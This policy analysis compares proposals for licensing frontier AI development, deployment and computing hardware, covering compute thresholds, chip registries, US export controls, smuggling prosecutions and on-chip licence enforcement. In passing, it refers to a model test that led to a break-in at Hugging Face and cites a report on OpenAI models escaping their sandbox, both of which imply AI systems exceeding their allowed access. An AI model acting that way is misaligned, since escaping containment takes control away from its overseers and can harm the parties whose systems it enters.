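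Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, objected that the bill would sacrifice medical and economic benefits because of speculative risks, while China carried on. The bill would direct the US government to seek an international ban, and Sanders urged President Trump to raise the subject with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. This only partly answers Castro, because the American pause would not depend on an agreement. That same week, Trump repeated his opposition to global control of AI, and Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Casar was promoting a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, hoping to win some Republican votes.

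### The designs side by side

| Design | What needs permission | Threshold | Main conditions | Regulator | Sanctions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Development, deployment and data centres | Compute at first, capabilities later | Notice of large runs, tests, security, customer checks | New regulator | Refusal of a licence | Company proposal |
| Smith, 2024 | One, two or all three stages, depending on the structure | Frontier models | Security, repeated tests, monitoring after release | Commerce, Energy or a new body | Refusal or loss of a licence | Analyst's proposal |
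| Romney framework, 2024 | Release | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Safeguards against four kinds of weapon | Four options, including a new agency | Refusal, or a licence for limited release | Became a bill |
| Romney bill, 2024 | Nothing in advance, but the office can prohibit a release | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for data-centre reports | Government-designed test, security standards | New office in the Commerce Department | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day | Defunct |
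| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Development of advanced AI | Advanced AI systems | Permits, hardware monitoring | New dedicated office | Civil liability; emergency powers | Model bill, succeeded by another in 2025 |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Training and release | A large amount of training compute | Security, monitored training, an experiment for each requirement | Federal regulator | Refusal at either point | Research proposal |
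| ControlAI, undated | Training, data centres and applications | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP; 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | Risk plans, shutdown procedures, hardware tracking | Independent national regulator | Loss of licences, deletion of systems, prosecution | Campaign proposal |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Public release, with plans due before development | Advanced AI; outright ban on listed capabilities | Rules the new department would write | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced, not law |

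### What a single licence would miss

Smith and *Certified Safe* both argue that regulation has to begin well before release. Looking at each licence separately shows how much the stages depend on one another.

If a country licensed only hardware, it could keep large clusters away from unsuitable buyers and require secure buildings and networks. But a licence holder could train any model and publish its weights without testing it. Running those weights would probably take too few chips to need a licence.

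A development licence would come early enough for the regulator to require protection against theft and a secure environment for tests. It would miss dangers that appeared only in the finished model, and it would not control whether the company published the weights unless the regulator had settled that in advance. It would not cover models trained abroad and sold at home. Developers could also evade it easily unless the regulator had some information about who was using large clusters.

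On its own, a release licence prevents more misuse by customers than either of the others, because the regulator can test the actual model. It would not cover theft during training or the company's internal use of the model, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Even all three licences together could leave internal deployment uncovered. To cover it, the law would have to either keep the development licence in force until public release, with conditions on how staff use the model, or treat internal deployment as a release. The Sanders–Casar bill prohibits internal deployment of systems with precursor traits instead of licensing it.

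The stages can depend on one another without each needing its own licence. The other two licences depend on the hardware stage mainly for information about who has enough chips for a large training run, which the Romney framework would collect through reports. A developer's licence could also require the developer to use a secure data centre. A separate hardware licence adds the power to refuse a buyer or close an unsafe site, which is easier to justify for the largest clusters than for a site with 100 chips.

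Smith's single licence would cover the same stages with one application, which would reduce delay. But the regulator would have to grant it before anyone knew what the model could do, and then be willing to withdraw it after the developer had paid to build the model.

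## Deciding who needs a licence

Whichever stages a legislature licenses, it needs a trigger, meaning a test for who has to apply. A trigger that is too broad subjects fairly harmless models to needless regulation, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns, while one that is too narrow leaves out dangerous models. Laws and proposals use four kinds of trigger.

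| Trigger | What must be measured | Who has the figures | When they are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | The developer; a cloud provider can make a rough estimate | As a plan before training, as a total afterwards |
| Hardware capacity | Peak speed of the chips in a cluster | The cluster's owner and its chip supplier | Before the cluster starts work |
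| Capability | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | The developer, or an outside tester with access to the model | Partway through training at the earliest |
| Company size | Spending, revenue or staff | The company and its auditors | Once a year, though a company can report planned spending in advance |

Training compute is the most common criterion, according to Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*. California and New York have adopted the usual American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the European Union's (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

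### Counting the operations in a training run

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. The usual formula is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

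Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters. Training on each token takes 6 × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, operations, so the run reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens. A model twice as large would reach that total after half as many tokens. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, *N* counts only the weights in use, so a very large model can still stay below the threshold.

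The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining once used about 99 per cent of developers' training compute. By mid-2025, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), observers thought that later stages took 10 to 20 per cent. These include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. If the later stages made up 20 per cent of the total, a developer that stopped pretraining at 8.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would end up at about 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The law would have to specify whether the later stages count.

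Other cases are harder to decide, such as when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, another model generates some of the training data, or a model goes on learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a much more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. They do not think these questions are unanswerable, but they expect different states to answer them differently, so the same model could need permission in one state and not in another.

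### From a training threshold to a number of chips

The time a cluster needs for a run is

*T* = *C* ÷ (*n* × *s* × *u*)

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the peak speed of each chip and *u* is the share of that speed the cluster achieves in practice. The 100 or so chips at which ControlAI's compute licence would begin, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need 10<sup>8</sup> seconds at full speed, or a little over three years, to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At a more realistic 40 per cent, they would need almost eight. To finish in 90 days at 40 per cent, a developer would need about 3,200 chips.

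| Peak capacity | Chips | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (ControlAI's compute licence) | 100 | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 3.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 3,200 | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s (the 2024 Senate bill's reporting line) | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

ControlAI's compute licence would cover small operators, many of them universities or firms that only run finished models. The Senate bill's threshold, by contrast, is too high, because a cluster just below it could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days.

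A regulator could avoid both problems by working backwards from the longest training run it considers plausible. If that is a year, the hardware threshold corresponding to a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP should be about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, or 800 chips. The law would have to treat linked sites as one cluster, because four sites with just under 800 chips each could together finish the run in about 90 days. It would also have to specify the numerical precision at which chip speed is measured, since the same chip can perform about twice as many operations a second with less precise numbers.

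Hardware triggers also change who has to apply, because the duty falls on the cluster's owner. Most American frontier AI laws have avoided putting duties on cluster owners. CSIS notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that supply compute.

### How many models are above the line

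In February 2025 *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) knew of no model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. By April there were an estimated two, along with about 30 above 10<sup>25</sup>, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Extrapolating from past growth, that paper forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
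|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

On the median forecast, the higher threshold would cover more models in 2028 than the lower one did in 2025. There would be fewer companies than models, since each company may release several, but a regulator that planned for two applications would have far too few staff to handle 81.

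The growth also means that cheaper models need a licence. Renting 3,200 chips for 90 days, or about 7 million chip-hours, would cost $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on these grounds to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. He wrote that its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that the leading models by then took about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

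One reply is to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes this to be the intention behind the 10<sup>26</sup> figure. The European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). SB 53 provides for a review of whether its definitions need updating, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. SB 1047 would have made part of the adjustment automatic. It covered only models that had cost at least $100 million in compute, so as computing became cheaper, the law would have stopped covering runs of a given size.

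### Why the same number comes to mean less

The case for a compute threshold rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. But better data and better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that researchers use "effective compute" to adjust the raw count for such gains. If new methods cut the compute needed for some ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train would take only about 10<sup>24</sup> two years later, and a threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall almost tenfold.

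So whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the licence is for. It should rise with the frontier if the aim is to examine the newest and least understood models, but fall if the aim is to control a particular danger, such as help with making a chemical weapon. Sacks's objection is strongest against a law with the first aim and weak against one with the second, because a model that can help make a chemical weapon is still dangerous after better models appear.

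Developers can also make a small model more capable through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. The small model acquires some of the larger model's abilities with less training compute, so it may not need a licence unless the law also counts the compute used to produce those outputs.

Another method is to spend more compute when the model is in use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through problems at length before answering, and did better on many tasks when given longer to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They cite a talk by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who compared the gain from such reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Even if the true figure is far lower, a threshold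 based only on training compute would not account for this gain.

A developer could also split the work among smaller models. Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 about combining several smaller models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large one. Further training of an existing model raises the same problem. SB 1047 would have covered a model made by fine-tuning (training further) a covered model if the extra training passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million, according to AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Such a rule works only if officials add up successive rounds of fine-tuning, since a developer could otherwise keep each round just below the limit.

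Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports the worry that, under SB 53, a developer might keep a model just under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or arrange its business to keep revenue below $500 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* accepts that compute is an imprecise measure and limits its use to identifying models that might be dangerous. Tests then show whether they are. This is a sound use of compute as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold, but distillation and longer reasoning make that less likely.

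### The exemption in California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced two bills that rely on the 10<sup>25</sup> figure. AB 1 would lower the model threshold in SB 53 from 10<sup>26</sup>, according to Mowshowitz (*RTFB*, 2026). SB 27 is meant to slow AI research. It would not create a licence, but the dispute over its trigger applies equally to licensing. White (*California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*) describes SB 27 as one of several AI safety bills for the session that starts in January 2027.

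SB 27 would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving laboratories. The bill would limit the share of their compute they could devote to frontier research and require them to wait, after finishing a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, before using it to automate that research. It does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

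The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but thinks the 10<sup>25</sup> line could defeat the bill's purpose. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that a company could do its research with models just below the line. They argue that algorithms are probably improving so fast that a new model of that size would beat the larger, older models that the waiting period allowed. The company would then lose little by waiting. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

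They find several other ways round the trigger:

- The $1 billion test counts only research on models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a company could shift work to smaller models until it no longer qualified.
- Start-ups could do research with a large developer's newest model, without a waiting period, and the results might find their way back to the developer.
- Each developer could choose how to count operations, and could assign its chips so that the share going to research looked small.

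Nobody outside the companies would have to verify the reports on compute use until October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect.

Sacks thinks the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is too low and Lifland and colleagues think it leaves out too much, but they are worried about different companies. Sacks wants to protect start-ups, which SB 27 already exempts through its $1 billion test. SB 27's exemption for smaller models mainly helps large developers, so the legislature could remove it without burdening start-ups. Sacks's objection is more relevant to AB 1, where a lower model threshold could bring in new developers.

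### Licensing companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make coverage depend mainly on the company. Sample wording in their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and legislators without technical training can understand it.

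Their main argument is that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, not from the properties of a model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its staff, or quietly drop an internal safety check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons can consult a weaker model that has it. American law offers a precedent by regulating many financial firms as firms, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The law approves drugs as products because a drug rarely changes in that way after it leaves the factory.

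Licensing companies rather than individual models also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law requiring permission for each new model would need a definition that ignored trivial changes and caught important ones. A licensed company could instead report at regular intervals, and whenever it made a decision likely to produce a large gain in capability. The regulator would lose some leverage, because it could no longer block a single model by withholding approval unless a condition in the company's licence allowed it to.

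A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot in such a small industry. They have no good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well below the threshold. SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in future. Newsom had made a related criticism when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that its focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

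Legislators have tended to combine tests. An earlier version of SB 53 added a revenue threshold of $100 million to its compute threshold to spare smaller start-ups, and by September 2025 the figure had risen to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Revenue is a weaker guide than spending, because a laboratory with rich investors can train a frontier model before it has many customers. Under the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, coverage would depend on a company's valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, staff numbers and training compute. To be covered, a company would also have to control AI systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

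In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, regardless of size, with independent checks throughout development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Universal standards would cover developers below the threshold, but they would be far harder to enforce through licences, because every small developer would have to wait for permission.

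### Triggers based on what a model can do

A trigger based on a model's capabilities tracks the danger most closely. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, its developer would need a licence, even if training it took little compute or money. The Sanders–Casar bill's list of "precursor" traits works this way, though it triggers a ban instead of a licence requirement.

Officials cannot use a capability trigger to decide whether to allow a cluster or the start of a training run, because the model does not yet exist to be tested. Developers can forecast abilities from smaller models and test partly trained versions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that abilities are hardest to establish during training, which is also when some of the worst ones may appear. By the time a test gives a clear result, the weights may already be worth stealing. A capability trigger is therefore better suited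 to a deployment licence than to a hardware or development licence.

Requiring a licence only after a company finds a dangerous ability also gives developers a reason not to test for one. A legislature could prevent this by using compute or spending to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide who needs a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that test results could also help officials keep a compute threshold up to date. Officials could test models of different sizes, find roughly where a dangerous ability appears, and set the threshold below that point.

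Some capability triggers might have to be secret, because publishing the test could reveal which steps in building a weapon are hardest. But a developer cannot obey a threshold it is not allowed to see, and it would be unfair to punish it for crossing one unknowingly. The law could require every developer above a public compute or spending threshold to submit its models for classified testing. A developer would need a licence only after officials notified it that a model had crossed the secret threshold. Appeals would have to go to a body whose members had security clearance and could examine the test.

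## Licensing chips, data centres and cloud computing

Chips are physical objects, so a developer cannot make copies and send them anywhere, as it can with data and algorithms, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason to regulate hardware. The supply of AI chips is also highly concentrated. Nvidia dominates their design, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes essential equipment for the factories. A regulator could use sales records from a few such companies to identify the first buyer of almost every advanced AI chip.

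In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so a law could cover these chips without affecting phones, cars or office computers. Keeping track of them after the first sale is harder, as American export controls have shown.

### How a hardware licence would work

No country requires a licence to install AI chips within its borders, so any description of how licensing would work has to rely on proposals and export rules. Suppose a firm wants to build a data centre with 5,000 chips and rent most of them out.

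The firm's application would state who owns it, where the chips will go, how it will guard them and who is likely to rent them. The regulator would have to check the firm's parent companies too, since a subsidiary in one country may belong to a group in another. After approval, the supplier would report the serial number of each chip it shipped, and the firm would report each chip it received. An official could then compare the two lists to see whether any chips had gone missing. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends combining a central chip registry with checks on where the chips are.

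The licence would then require the firm running the site to protect the weights of any model trained there with guards, network defences and staff vetting. The firm would also carry out know-your-customer checks to establish who each tenant was, who owned it and what it wanted the chips for. The firm could roughly estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the hours of use, without reading the tenant's data. If the estimate approached the threshold for a development licence, the firm would ask to see that licence and report the run.

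Regular reports would cover broken chips, chips moved to other sites and unusually large jobs. Inspectors would check them against the registry, preferably without warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises an American bill for allowing only "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

Resale is the easiest step to overlook. Before selling 1,000 old chips, the firm would have to confirm that the buyer had a licence, and the chips would stay on the firm's record until the buyer registered them. Otherwise the regulator would lose track of them after one or two sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia had difficulty controlling diversion because it probably began with the "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three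 tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

### Buyers, operators and cloud customers

The chip buyer, the data centre operator and the customer renting computing time may be three different companies. Each would know something the regulator needs, so a sensible law would give them different duties.

| | Chip buyer | Data-centre operator | Cloud customer |
|---|---|---|---|
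| Needs permission to | Acquire chips above a set total capacity | Run a large cluster or rent it out | Rent more than a set amount of compute |
| Main duties | Register every chip; report losses and resale | Secure the site; check customers; report large jobs; admit inspectors | Disclose its identity, owner and purpose; not pass access on to others |
| Knows best | Who owns the chips | How much compute each customer uses | What the chips are computing |
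| Likely sanction | Ban on further purchases | Closure of the cluster | Loss of access |

The operator is the most useful of the three to a regulator, because it can cut off a customer within minutes. But when Google trains a model on its own chips in its own data centre, it has all three roles, and a know-your-customer check would mean Google vetting itself. For a company like this, the regulator would have to rely on inspections and the conditions of the development licence.

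### American export licences for AI chips

The United States has licensed exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the applications. At first, the rules depended on the chips' destination. In November 2023, BIS also began requiring a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) notes that this requirement has stayed in force through later policy changes.

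The most ambitious version was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which came close to a worldwide hardware licence. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it extended licensing to the whole world, created special authorisations for data centres and controlled the export of some model weights. Approved data centres would have had to meet baseline security standards from January 2026. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving large clusters to those who accepted safety and security conditions. The rule never took practical effect. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, when most of the duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

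In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, resemble those of a domestic hardware licence. The Chinese recipient had to screen remote users, and a product's shipments to China could not exceed half its American sales. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but does not seem to have slowed China's effort to replace American chips with its own.

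Until late 2026, companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore use American chips in a third country's data centre without anyone needing a licence for the service.

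The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows the gap. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Operators that start serving such customers later also need a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule.

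Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The AI chip widely used in 2023 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and about 750 of these chips reach the threshold. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need a little over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A regulator who set the threshold at the number of chips needed to perform that much computation in the longest plausible training run would choose almost the same number. Because the score depends on the number of bits, a chip gets about the same score when it works faster with less precise numbers.

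BIS counts data centres that are networked to work as a unified whole as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster among several buildings. This shows that a government can write a usable hardware threshold. But export licensing depends mainly on who controls the chips and where they are, and very little on how safely the user develops AI.

### Smuggling and enforcement

More than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If each were as fast as the common chip of 2023, they could fill about 140 clusters of 3,200 chips, and each cluster could complete a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in 90 days. The estimate is very uncertain because statisticians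 have to guess how many smuggling schemes remain undiscovered. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten, which give a minimum.

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against a Chinese national in a New York smuggling case in which it had already charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other people. Prosecutors allege that the three defendants in the new indictment, including the co-founder, diverted servers containing Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military. The defendants allegedly used front companies to disguise the orders, and replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B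 Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) describes it as a $2.5 billion case. In a separate case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

These cases show that enforcement catches some smugglers, but BIS has few staff to police a supply chain that crosses many countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can locate a server only until someone unpacks it.

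A domestic licence would be easier to enforce in some ways than controls on exports to China. Inspectors would have legal powers at the site, and a cluster of 5,000 chips needs a building, a large power supply and maintenance, which could help them find it. Smugglers into China only have to get the chips across the border, where American officials cannot follow. But American customers can now buy these chips freely, so a licence would give some of them a new reason to evade the law.

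### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require makers to equip exported AI chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the location requirement and lets it accept on-site audits instead of electronic tracking. According to the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo (2026), congressional negotiators put this bill and two others on export controls for chips and chipmaking equipment into the annual defence bill, whose text appeared on 8 December 2026. When the newspaper reported this the next day, both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

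The CSET researchers compared five ways of locating a chip and found that only two, visiting the chip and timing its replies to signals, are good enough to use now. In the timing method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its own secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot speed it up. To fake a location, a smuggler would have to get the key out of the chip, or run the chip near the server and use it remotely.

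In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and they warn that timing has serious limitations. But timing would have caught the alleged replica servers, because a replica has no genuine chip to sign the reply.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. IAPS also thinks software-only tracking is feasible and fairly cheap,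 and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that a government could introduce in about a year.

A more basic problem, according to Tech Policy Press, is that a chip's location does not identify its user. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Tracking therefore complements checks on cloud customers but cannot replace them. Others fear that tracking would let the government spy on companies. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

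### Licences built into the chip

A chip could also enforce the licence itself. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing, and present it as an option for a future in which the risks justify it. The details vary between designs, but the basic procedure would be as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a copy of the regulator's public key. The chip can use this key to recognise the regulator's digital signature, but nobody can use it to forge one.
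2. The regulator issues a signed licence for a particular chip, stating how much work the chip may do and when the permission expires.
3. The owner loads the licence, and the chip verifies the signature. A counter that can only go up prevents the owner from using the same licence twice.
4. A meter inside the chip subtracts each operation from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out or the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one.

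Suppose each licence allowed 10<sup>21</sup> operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 per cent, would use this up in about 29 days. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need 10,000 of these licences, so the regulator would know, before any training began, roughly how much computing an owner could do. A smuggled chip would be useless within a month, provided the regulator knew it was missing and refused to renew the licence.

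*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate system. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inspect the instructions and data passing through, and apply rules that the authorities could update. For example, it might require a valid licence only for computations above a certain size. A sealed enclosure around both processors would erase their secret keys if anyone tried to open it, and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The chip would stop working unless its owner installed regular updates, perhaps every three months.

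Parts of this technology exist. Cloud companies use confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. But Petrie and colleagues noted that, as of April 2025, the version for AI chips did not support work spread over several chips, which any large training run requires. They were confident that some variant of their design was feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. O'Gara and colleagues add that designers would have to make the system work with many kinds of chip and network, protect owners' trade secrets and allow for a long lead time before mass production.

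Security is the hardest part, because the owner holds the chip and may have years to attack it. An attacker might open the enclosure without triggering the alarm, extract a key, reset the counter or falsify the meter's readings. A software flaw could let the owners of thousands of chips evade the rules at once, and a thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to everyone. O'Gara and colleagues think the protection may have to withstand a foreign government. A domestic licence would need much less protection against an American cloud company, which has a reputation and a lot of property to lose.

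Whoever issues the licences could also stop a large part of the economy's computing, through abuse, a mistake or a server failure. Longer licences would reduce this danger, but would let a stolen chip run for longer. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several parties could share control of the rules, and consider types of work that the authorities could never block. They also separate the mechanism that destroys a chip from the processor that receives updates, so that nobody could destroy a chip remotely.

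### Old chips, new capacity and scattered clusters

Any new requirement would come too late for chips already sold. Owners cannot add a sealed enclosure to them, and a registry would start with no record of many resales. This problem would shrink as new chips were sold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and no old chips wore out, chips sold before a law took effect would make up about 40 per cent of total capacity after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three.

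Old chips could be enough for dangerous work even if they were a small share of all chips, so a regulator would want them on the register too. BIS has faced a similar problem abroad. Its May 2026 guidance let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they had (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)), whereas the November rule gave operators with certain customers 90 days to apply. A domestic law could likewise set a deadline for owners of large clusters to register, and ban the sale of unregistered chips after that.

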